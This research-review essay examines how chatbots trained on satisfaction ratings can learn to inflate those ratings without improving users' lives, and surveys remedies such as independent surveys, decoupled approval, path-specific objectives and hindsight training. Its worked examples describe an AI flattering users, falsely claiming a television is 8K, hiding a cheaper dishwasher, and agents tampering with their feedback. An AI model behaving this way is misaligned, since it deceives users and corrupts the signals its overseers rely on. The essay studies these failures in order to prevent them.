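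A direct test would take several models that differ in persuasive skill but are about equally good at helping, and train each to raise users' satisfaction. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of the models or to no chatbot, then record their satisfaction ratings and a measure of wellbeing that the chatbot could influence only by improving their lives. If the more persuasive models raised ratings more without a matching rise in wellbeing, persuasive skill would have widened the gap. A second set of models that differ in how well they help would show how much of that widening could be offset by better help. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per model to detect a difference in wellbeing of 0.1 standard deviations between two models.

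*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports what may be the closest existing design, a set of randomized trials that followed people over time. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it act more or less like someone seeking a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion and gradual self-disclosure. They studied how the strength of this behaviour affected people's liking for the AI, their desire to keep using it, and their wellbeing. A similar trial could vary persuasive skill instead.

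## Keeping the measurement out of the system's reach

To test whether a chatbot's persuasive skill widens the gap, researchers would need a measure that the chatbot could influence only by improving people's lives. Probably no survey fully meets that standard, but an independent one comes much closer than a thumbs-up button inside the chat. Independence has several conditions, and a survey can meet some but not others.

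### What independence requires

Someone other than the system has to choose the respondents, and choose them at random. A person's chance of getting the questionnaire then doesn't depend on what they would say, which rules out review gating and the other selection tactics. But the average will still be too high if contented users reply more readily than unhappy ones, and people who left in disgust may not be on the list from which respondents are chosen.

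The system also must not be able to tell who will be surveyed, or when. A chatbot that knew which 500 users would be surveyed on Friday could cheer them up on Thursday night. If the survey instead reaches one user in a thousand, on a random day of the year, the chatbot would have to lift a thousand people's moods on all 365 days to be sure of improving one answer. If it managed that, hedonists would say it had made those people better off. Hiding the schedule is less effective against skewed memories, because they can last until the survey arrives.

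Someone other than the chatbot has to ask the questions. This removes most of the politeness bias, and the chatbot's opportunity to ask for a high rating, provided people believe that it won't see their answers. People may still give generous ratings out of kindness, as they apparently did in the online labour market even when workers could rarely tell who had rated them.

The last condition is that people's satisfaction ratings don't feed back into training. The system may still have ways to influence the ratings, but training won't reward it for using them. A chatbot trained only on correctness might sometimes flatter people, but its training would not make flattery more common just because flattered people give higher scores.

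Even when a survey meets all four conditions, the system being measured can still influence respondents' standards and beliefs. Suppose a clinic tells a patient that nothing more can be done for her back, although a treatment exists. Three months later a national statistics office happens to phone her, and the clinic never sees the results. She rates her care a 7, the same rating she would have given the clinic. Her rating reflects what she believes was possible, which the clinic had already changed, rather than politeness or an unusually good mood.

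### The American hospital survey

The Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS) shows how far an institution can go towards meeting these conditions. The survey belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans. CMS publishes each hospital's scores and uses them in setting payments. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), the scores published in April 2026 came from about 2.32 million completed questionnaires at 4,349 hospitals.

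Hospitals give a survey company lists of their discharged patients. The company removes those who aren't eligible, such as prisoners and people who went on to a nursing home or hospice. Each month it surveys a random sample of the rest, or all of them. Hospitals large enough to do so must obtain at least 300 completed questionnaires a year. In CMS's worked example, 17% of patients are ineligible and 26% of the others reply, so about 21.6% of discharges (0.83 × 0.26) produce a completed questionnaire. A hospital aiming for 335, to leave a margin, needs to sample about 1,551 discharges a year. The company must keep surveying after it reaches 300, so nobody can stop the survey while the scores look good.

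CMS's *HCAHPS Minimum Business Requirements* (2025) allow only organizations approved by the agency to run the survey. In the second quarter of 2025, 18 approved companies handled 99.98% of the questionnaires, and 18 hospitals that ran their own surveys handled the rest. The companies first contact patients between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave the hospital, when the relief of going home may have faded.

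Hospitals must not try to influence the answers. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024), a draft of the manual now in force, forbid staff to wear buttons saying "Always" or "10", top answers on the questionnaire. Staff may not hint that the hospital will benefit from good answers, or ask patients similar questions beforehand. They may ask "Are the nurses answering your questions?" but not "Did the nurses always answer your questions?" Hospitals may put up posters encouraging patients to reply, but may not show them the questionnaire before they go home. The staff who cared for a patient should not be able to find out whether that patient replied.

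There are still gaps. The hospital compiles the list of patients, so anyone it leaves off gets no questionnaire. CMS prefers the covering letter to be on the hospital's own letterhead, which may make patients feel that the hospital is asking. Where a company surveys every eligible patient, staff can easily work out who will get a questionnaire. A low response rate can also distort the results. Suppose 80% of patients are satisfied, and 28% of the satisfied patients reply but only 18% of the others do. The overall response rate is then 26%, but 86% of respondents are satisfied. An error that every hospital shares does little harm to comparisons between them, and CMS adjusts the scores before publishing them, but a hospital that discouraged only its unhappy patients from replying would still gain an advantage.

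The rules suggest what CMS thinks hospitals might try, but they don't measure how often hospitals try it. CMS's overseers visit survey companies and analyse the data the companies submit. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) also requires companies to include test letters to the overseers in their mailings on request. These checks are better suited to catching a company that alters its letters than a nurse who tells patients she hopes for a ten.

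The closest measured evidence comes from Roberts and colleagues, who found that medical practices with high scores on a related survey were more likely to let those scores affect their pay. In 2017, a new payment scheme replaced the one they studied. It also left practices a lot of choice, since they could pick any six of nearly 300 quality measures, and publishing patients' experiences became optional for all of them. HCAHPS is stricter because most general hospitals face a penalty if they don't take part.

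CMS wants HCAHPS scores to give hospitals a reason to improve, so the survey is not meant to meet the condition about feedback. Hospitals therefore gain from anything that still pleases patients weeks later, even if it eventually harms those patients. Critics argued, for example, that the questions on pain rewarded doctors for prescribing opioids. CMS stopped counting pain management towards payments from the 2018 fiscal year, and dropped the survey's remaining pain questions for patients discharged from October 2019. Better sampling would not have solved this problem, because a patient who is grateful for the pills is answering honestly.

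### Official happiness indices

Unlike hospitals, which can't redesign HCAHPS, governments can redesign their own statistics. Frey and Stutzer's *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008) argues that governments, officials and interest groups will manipulate a national happiness index once it matters politically. Its evidence comes from other statistics. Some governments lowered the official unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed in the workforce. Several European countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the euro. A government that can't manipulate one measure of wellbeing can promote one of many others, such as life satisfaction or the share of the day that people spend in an unpleasant state.

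Frey and Stutzer also expect citizens to misreport once they realize that their answers influence policy. Residents of a region might claim to be miserable to attract money. This seems a smaller danger than manipulation by ministers. One respondent among thousands can hardly affect the result, so few people would bother to lie without an organized campaign, whereas a minister can shift the whole figure by changing a definition.

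These examples show that governments have a motive to manipulate and have done similar things, but none involves a happiness index, so they don't show that manipulation would succeed here. An independent statistics office that asks the same question every year would make manipulation much harder. *Happiness and Public Policies*, a 2022 report, similarly concludes that constitutional rules can reduce the distortion but can't eliminate it.

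In *Happiness and public choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) imagine two policies that would raise reported happiness even in an honest survey run by a perfect statistics office. One government makes its people humble, so that they appreciate material benefits more afterwards. Another gives everyone a "happiness pill". They argue that the aim of maximizing happiness doesn't settle whether such policies are acceptable, and that citizens should decide this when they agree on a constitution.

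They still want governments to publish happiness figures, preferably several, to inform public debate. But they also hope the figures will strengthen competition between parties and between regions. If voters reward politicians for a higher number, the number becomes a target again.

### Decoupled approval

A developer who trains on ratings has given up the condition about feedback. Two methods aim to let a system learn from people's judgments without rewarding it for influencing them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from a personal assistant that could learn to make its user easier to satisfy. In their method, the supervisor rates something other than what the system did:

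1. The system draws two actions independently, using the probabilities it currently gives to each possible action.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor rates the other, judging how good it would be in the long run.
4. Training makes the action that the supervisor rated more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose a chatbot gives honest advice half the time and flatters the other half. Honest advice deserves a 6 and flattery a 4, but flattery puts users in a good mood, which adds 5 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, honesty gets a 6 and flattery a 9. With decoupled approval, half of the ratings for each kind of reply come from users the chatbot has just flattered. Honesty then averages 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 and flattery 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. Both scores are inflated equally, so training favours honesty.

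The method assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions are "self-aggrandizing", meaning that they raise their own ratings in particular. Suppose flattery convinces users that flattery is good for them, and so adds 5 points only to ratings of flattery. If a share p of the chatbot's replies are flattering, the average rating is 4 + 5p for flattery and stays at 6 for honesty. Training then makes flattery rarer if p starts below 0.4, and more common if it starts above. This fits their suspicion that the method can still work while such actions are rare. Decoupling therefore deals better with a passing mood, which affects all ratings, than with a changed belief about one kind of reply.

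The supervisor must also be able to judge the long-run effects of an action nobody has taken. People who ask for advice often can't do that.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
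|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because approval of one action at a time gave the agent no reason to look for chances to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% in a second version of the algorithm. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

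The approval in these tests came from another trained network, not from people, and none of the agents was a language model. A chatbot would pose an extra difficulty, because someone has to read an unsent reply to rate it, and a persuasive reply can win that person over.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a more general approach, which includes decoupled approval as a special case. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example. Training then works like this:

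1. The designers decide which parts of the world are delicate, such as users' tastes.
2. They choose a default for the system's behaviour, such as recommending articles at random.
3. They use a causal model to estimate how the delicate part would have developed under that default.
4. They score each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part had developed that way, whatever the action really did to it.
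5. They train the system on these scores.

A system can convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but if the default is to leave him alone, it has to use the unconverted Bob's evaluations throughout. Three steps of exposure now count as −300 instead of 100, and leaving him alone still earns 30, so the system has no reason to convert him. For satisfaction ratings, the system would earn R(w₁, c₀) instead of R(w₁, c₁). R(w₁, c₀) is the report people would give if their wellbeing changed as it did but their mood, standards and beliefs had developed without the system, so the system would earn nothing by widening the gap.

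The causal model is the hardest part to supply. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal these effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Nobody can reliably simulate how someone's standards would have developed over a year without a chatbot. Blocking the paths through standards and beliefs also removes the reward for good therapy and teaching as well as for manipulation.

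The method also assumes that the delicate part is "stable", meaning that a system which isn't trying to change it will do it little harm. In a simulation where this assumption failed, recommenders chose among ten kinds of article for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. At intervals, copies of the highest-scoring recommenders replaced the lowest-scoring ones. This favoured recommenders that made users more predictable. When Farquhar and colleagues used path-specific scores to pick the winners, users' tastes drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. The drift didn't stop, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift. These tests didn't involve a language model either.

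### When an independent survey picks the winner

A company may keep survey answers out of training and still use them to choose between finished versions of its product. For example, an outside firm might survey a random sample of each version's users, and the company might keep the version with the highest average satisfaction. This makes the average a target, however carefully the firm runs the survey.

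As in an A/B test, the winning version will probably look better than it is. If ten versions are equally good and each mean score has a standard error of 0.1 points, the highest score will be about 0.15 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true value on average. With a hundred versions, the gap would be about 0.25 points. A company that repeated the ten-way test every month and added up the apparent gains would report an improvement of about 1.8 points a year even if nothing had changed.

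Surveying new users of the winning version would correct that error, but it would not correct for the version's influence on how users answer. Suppose one of the ten versions lowers users' standards, so that they answer 0.2 points higher whoever asks, and the versions are otherwise equal. That version has about a two in three chance of coming top, compared with one in ten by chance alone. A second survey will find the same 0.2 points, because the version lowers the new users' standards too. Surveying four times as many respondents makes matters worse, because the standard error halves and this version then wins about 98% of the time.

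The company can reduce the selection pressure on the survey by choosing a version using other criteria and surveying users only to check the final choice. But if it rejects a version that scores badly and tries another, it is again selecting on the survey, though with far fewer comparisons than in years of A/B tests.

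## Checking reports against later outcomes

A patient whose clinic has hidden a treatment from her may rate her care a 7 even when an independent interviewer asks. If she learns of the treatment a year later, her rating will probably fall. Time can correct some false beliefs that a change of interviewer cannot. Researchers can therefore compare immediate ratings, given at the end of an interaction, with what happened to people afterwards, or they can collect hindsight ratings, given once people know the consequences.

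### Training on hindsight

When a chatbot recommends a television, the customer usually rates the advice before using the television. Her rating is partly a forecast shaped by the chatbot's own claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards chatbots for making people too optimistic.

They start from the customer's utility, which adds up what she gains and loses after the conversation, with later gains and losses counting for less. They then define two estimates of it:

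foresight value = average utility over the outcomes the customer expects

hindsight value = average utility over the outcomes a world model predicts

A world model is a program that simulates what would happen next. The chatbot's words may affect both values by persuading the customer to buy. They also affect the foresight value by changing how she expects the purchase to turn out.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K screen and none of the three televisions on sale has one. Liang and colleagues score a purchase without the required feature as −1, no purchase as 0, and a purchase with the feature as up to 1, depending on its price. An honest chatbot leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0 in both foresight and hindsight. If a chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set is 8K and she buys it, the foresight value is 1 because she believes the claim, and the hindsight value is −1 because the set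 lacks the feature.

In hindsight training, the customer makes her decision, the world model simulates the result, and she judges the chatbot only after seeing that result. The chatbot can therefore learn from a bad recommendation without anyone buying a bad television. This removes the reward for raising false hopes if the simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, which developers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may still make mistakes about televisions, but the chatbot can't add to them by exaggerating.

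The simulation also has to be roughly right. If the world model gives the cheapest set a probability p of being 8K, selling it on a false claim scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Honesty scores 0, so lying scores higher whenever p is above one half. The theory treats the customer's preferences as fixed, but she remembers the conversation when she gives her hindsight rating, so a chatbot could still gain by persuading her that resolution hardly matters.

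Liang and colleagues prove that judgments made in hindsight become more accurate as they cover a longer period. If people value each month at 90% of the month before, a comparison of two chatbots based on the first twelve months can be off by up to about 25% of the full range of possible utility. After three years, the maximum error falls to about 2%. The time needed depends on the choice being judged, from a few minutes for a screen to possibly years for a change of career.

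The experiments compared hindsight training with training on immediate feedback, using two small Llama models that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. One model trained on immediate feedback about shopping reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' utility was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model, a tenth the size of the larger Llama, simulated the outcomes.

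### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained with hindsight. Participants had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could ask about features and prices that the shop didn't display. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

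| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing immediate ratings would have found no reliable difference between the two chatbots, and might have kept the one that misled people. Customers who gave the other chatbot higher ratings tended to have made better purchases, but the misleading chatbot's ratings had no clear relation to purchase quality.

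The whole session took about five minutes, the shoppers weren't spending their own money, and the researchers told buyers the truth about their purchases. So the study shows how ratings change when people find out the truth, but not how often they find out in ordinary life. The training feedback also came from a simulated customer, though in a separate check that customer preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios.

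Hindsight training did not make the chatbot fully honest. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain because she didn't know about the cheaper model. Under Liang and colleagues' scoring, her purchase was worth 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1. They also tried showing evaluators the full information, which would expose such an omission, but real customers seldom have it.

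Outcomes can also be used directly to define success. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping model that learned for 14 days from simulated customers, some of whom thanked it politely and gave up. The model scored about 62 on its final test when the true outcome determined which attempts it learned from. When a program instead inferred success from customers' reactions, two of five runs scored 55 and 57, but the other three collapsed on the first day and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from one to three polite farewells that the program had mistaken for success.

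### Course ratings and later grades

In teaching, real outcomes can be tracked over a longer period. Students normally choose their courses, so a popular professor may attract better students. The US Air Force Academy avoids this problem by randomly assigning students to professors in required courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the academy's records on 10,534 students to study introductory calculus. All sections had the same syllabus and exam, and professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own students' grades. The students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus.

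Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst later had the sixth-best ratings. All the professors had seen the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some taught to it at the expense of deeper understanding, but they have no direct evidence of this. The differences were small for any one student. A professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their later results by about 0.05 standard deviations.

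The calculus exam was an objective outcome, but the professors whose students did well on it were mostly the same ones who received high ratings. An outcome measured too early can therefore have the same faults as an immediate rating.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) also found that teachers who did more to raise students' later grades got lower ratings. The study used data from Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned one year's students to classes. In the paper's 2011 draft, a teacher one standard deviation more effective was rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, which would move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile.

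The draft's explanation is that good teachers make students work hard, which weaker students especially dislike. In line with this, ratings agreed better with later grades in classes with many able students. Ratings also fell on cold and rainy days. If this explanation is right, students accurately reported how the course had been for them so far, including the effort. The draft estimates that having the best instead of the worst teacher in a course added about 14 euros a month to starting pay, so a student who hated the better teaching might reasonably think the extra pay wasn't worth it.

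Few universities assign students to instructors at random. Warnick, Light and Yim (2025) developed an alternative that compares students who previously took similar courses but now have different instructors. This method could let other universities check their ratings against later results.

### Satisfied patients and mortality

The medical evidence is harder to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign patients to be satisfied. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national American survey in which adults rated their care and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time for them. Of 36,428 people followed for an average of 3.9 years, 1,396 died. After adjustment for age, income, illness, earlier use of care and other factors, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied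 quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%) and spent 9% more on prescriptions in the following year.

One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by ordering tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. Another is confounding by illness, since very ill people may rely on their doctors more, appreciate them more and die sooner, even if their treatment is good. To test this second explanation, Fenton and colleagues excluded people who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. The extra risk rose to 44%, which counts against confounding by illness but doesn't rule out illness that the survey missed. *Satisfied to Death*, a letter by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), suggested several ways in which the study's methods could have produced the result.

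An overlapping team repeated the test with 92,952 people, counting deaths during the two years of the survey. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) found no link between satisfaction and death when it adjusted only for social and economic factors such as age, sex and income. When it also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied quarter, but the link appeared only among women.

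Adjusting for self-rated health could create a link of this kind. Suppose some people rate everything generously. If two women both describe their health as "very good", the more generous one is probably sicker, and she will also give her doctor a higher score. Among people who report the same health, higher satisfaction will then go with a higher risk of death, even if the doctors do nothing wrong. This explanation is less likely because Jerant and colleagues found much the same association after also adjusting for chronic conditions and use of care. The explanation also doesn't account for why men showed no such link.

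Other research links satisfaction with better care. In their review *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) found that better patient experiences were associated with better clinical outcomes and greater safety in hospitals. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a Harvard study in which hospitals with higher patient scores had lower death and readmission rates.

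Confounding can also make satisfaction look more beneficial than it is. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that healthier patients were more satisfied, and healthier patients are less likely to die whatever their doctors do. A hospital with plenty of nurses may also get higher satisfaction scores and better outcomes without either causing the other. Both sets of findings could be true, since a well-run hospital may be good at listening and at surgery while some of its doctors please patients by prescribing unnecessary drugs.

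None of these comparisons shows what happens when someone is rewarded for raising the score. Fenton and colleagues come closer by citing evidence that doctors whose pay depended more heavily on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for acute low back pain.

### What counts as a good outcome

Much advice aims at something harder to count than deaths or grades, such as a better job or marriage. In those cases, reported satisfaction can be checked against what people do later. Kaiser and Oswald found that people who report less satisfaction with a job or partner are more likely to leave within a year.

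Suppose 20% of a firm's employees who rate their jobs 6 usually leave within a year, compared with 16% of those who rate them 7. The firm introduces an app that raises the average rating from 6 to 7. If the jobs have improved, departures should fall to about 16%. If departures stay at 20%, the higher ratings probably reflect something else, such as employees being in a better mood when they answer. A recession can also reduce departures, so the firm would learn more by introducing the app in randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the others.

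Checking satisfaction ratings against later behaviour fails if the same influence changes both. If an employer convinces staff that every other firm is worse, the staff will give higher ratings and stay in their jobs.

Verifiable facts can also be a poor guide to wellbeing. A lawyer who retrains as a teacher may earn half as much and be much happier. A man with advanced cancer who stops chemotherapy to spend the summer at home may die sooner, but a hedonist could still think he chose well if his remaining weeks were much better. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy. In such cases, people's own reports are better evidence of their wellbeing than their income, survival or pain. When a rating and an outcome disagree, that alone doesn't show which one is misleading. In the shopping study, the researchers could tell because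 they had assigned each customer's requirement.

### A mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one chatbot mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, which users could turn on. Ordinary training would continue for tasks such as coding, where people can judge success immediately. In the new mode, users would choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it.

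Users who agreed to follow-ups would answer questions days or weeks later. The questions could include standard wellbeing scales and questions about the decision at hand, such as whether they regretted it. Anderson and colleagues would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and train on the answers only where researchers had validated them.

They also suggest training signals that require different amounts of resources. The one requiring the least would score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting users to consider another person's perspective. Another would use a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The one requiring the most would compare whole conversations by their results. For example, someone who keeps asking whether a date's silence means anything may like each reassuring reply, but weeks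 of reassurance can keep them from facing the truth. Training would penalize the chatbot for this only if it compared results over those weeks.

Follow-ups with users would improve on a thumbs-up. They would reveal that a pleasant chat about hobbies had no lasting benefit, as Luettgau and colleagues found, and could reach people who regretted sending a message Claude wrote but never reported it. Signals that are easier to collect are less promising as targets. A model rewarded for inviting users to consider another perspective may learn to add a stock sentence to every reply, and a model that predicts outcomes is a reward model with the usual weaknesses.

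The proposal is therefore stronger as a way to evaluate chatbots than as a way to train them. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises life satisfaction a month later by 0.02 standard deviations more than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need answers from about 39,000 users of each version. If one user in ten replied, it would have to ask 390,000 users of each. The largest companies could do this, but the result would apply only to the version as a whole. Training requires information about which of the dozens of replies each user received had helped, and the comparison would not provide it. Anderson and colleagues recognize this difficulty.

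### What a delay leaves open

Delaying a survey removes most of the effect of a passing mood, but it is much less effective against the other ways of raising a score, and it makes selection effects harder to avoid. Hamilton College (2025) describes a study in which postponing course evaluations until the next semester lowered response rates, especially among final-year students. The smaller group that answered was more racially representative, so a delay changes who is in the sample but doesn't always make it worse. A chatbot's follow-up survey would miss many people who had stopped using the chatbot, and people who chose a wellbeing mode might already differ from other users.

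Delaying the questionnaire also doesn't correct skewed memories, and it gives people's standards more time to change. If the chatbot itself sends the questionnaire, weeks of friendly conversation may make people more reluctant to criticize it.

A delay corrects only the false beliefs that later events expose. The customer who never heard about the $770 dishwasher will be just as satisfied a year later. A chatbot that stays in contact with its users can also influence how they interpret what happened, for instance by telling someone whose business failed that an ordinary job would have made them even unhappier. Simulated outcomes avoid this second problem because the customer sees the result before the chatbot can explain it away.

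Verifiable outcomes can become targets too. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) reviews 41 papers on the side effects of performance targets. Common problems included pursuing the target instead of its purpose, neglecting whatever wasn't measured, and gaming, for example by choosing easier patients or stopping the clock on waiting times. A chatbot rewarded for users' progress towards their goals could similarly encourage them to set easy goals. Carrell and West mention a proposal to write new exam questions each time so that teachers can't coach students on the answers. Evaluators could likewise vary the outcomes they check, without letting developers know in advance which ones they will use.

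Outcomes also arrive late. If a company replaces its model every two months, a three-month follow-up will describe a model it no longer offers. Simulation is faster, but long-term outcomes, such as the next ten years of a marriage, are harder to simulate than simple facts, such as a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold slowly and in several stages.

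Somebody also has to decide which outcomes are good, and tracking them means collecting information about people's private lives. Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection of paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons behind it and turn it off. To address privacy, they collect as little information as possible, with permission. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want companies to audit these too.

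Letting users set the goal helps, but their goals can change. Suppose a woman starts using the coach to save her marriage and decides a month later that she would rather leave. The coaching failed by her original goal, though it may have succeeded if she has no regrets. Letting her change the goal respects her judgment, but a coach rewarded for low regret could score higher by persuading her to change it.
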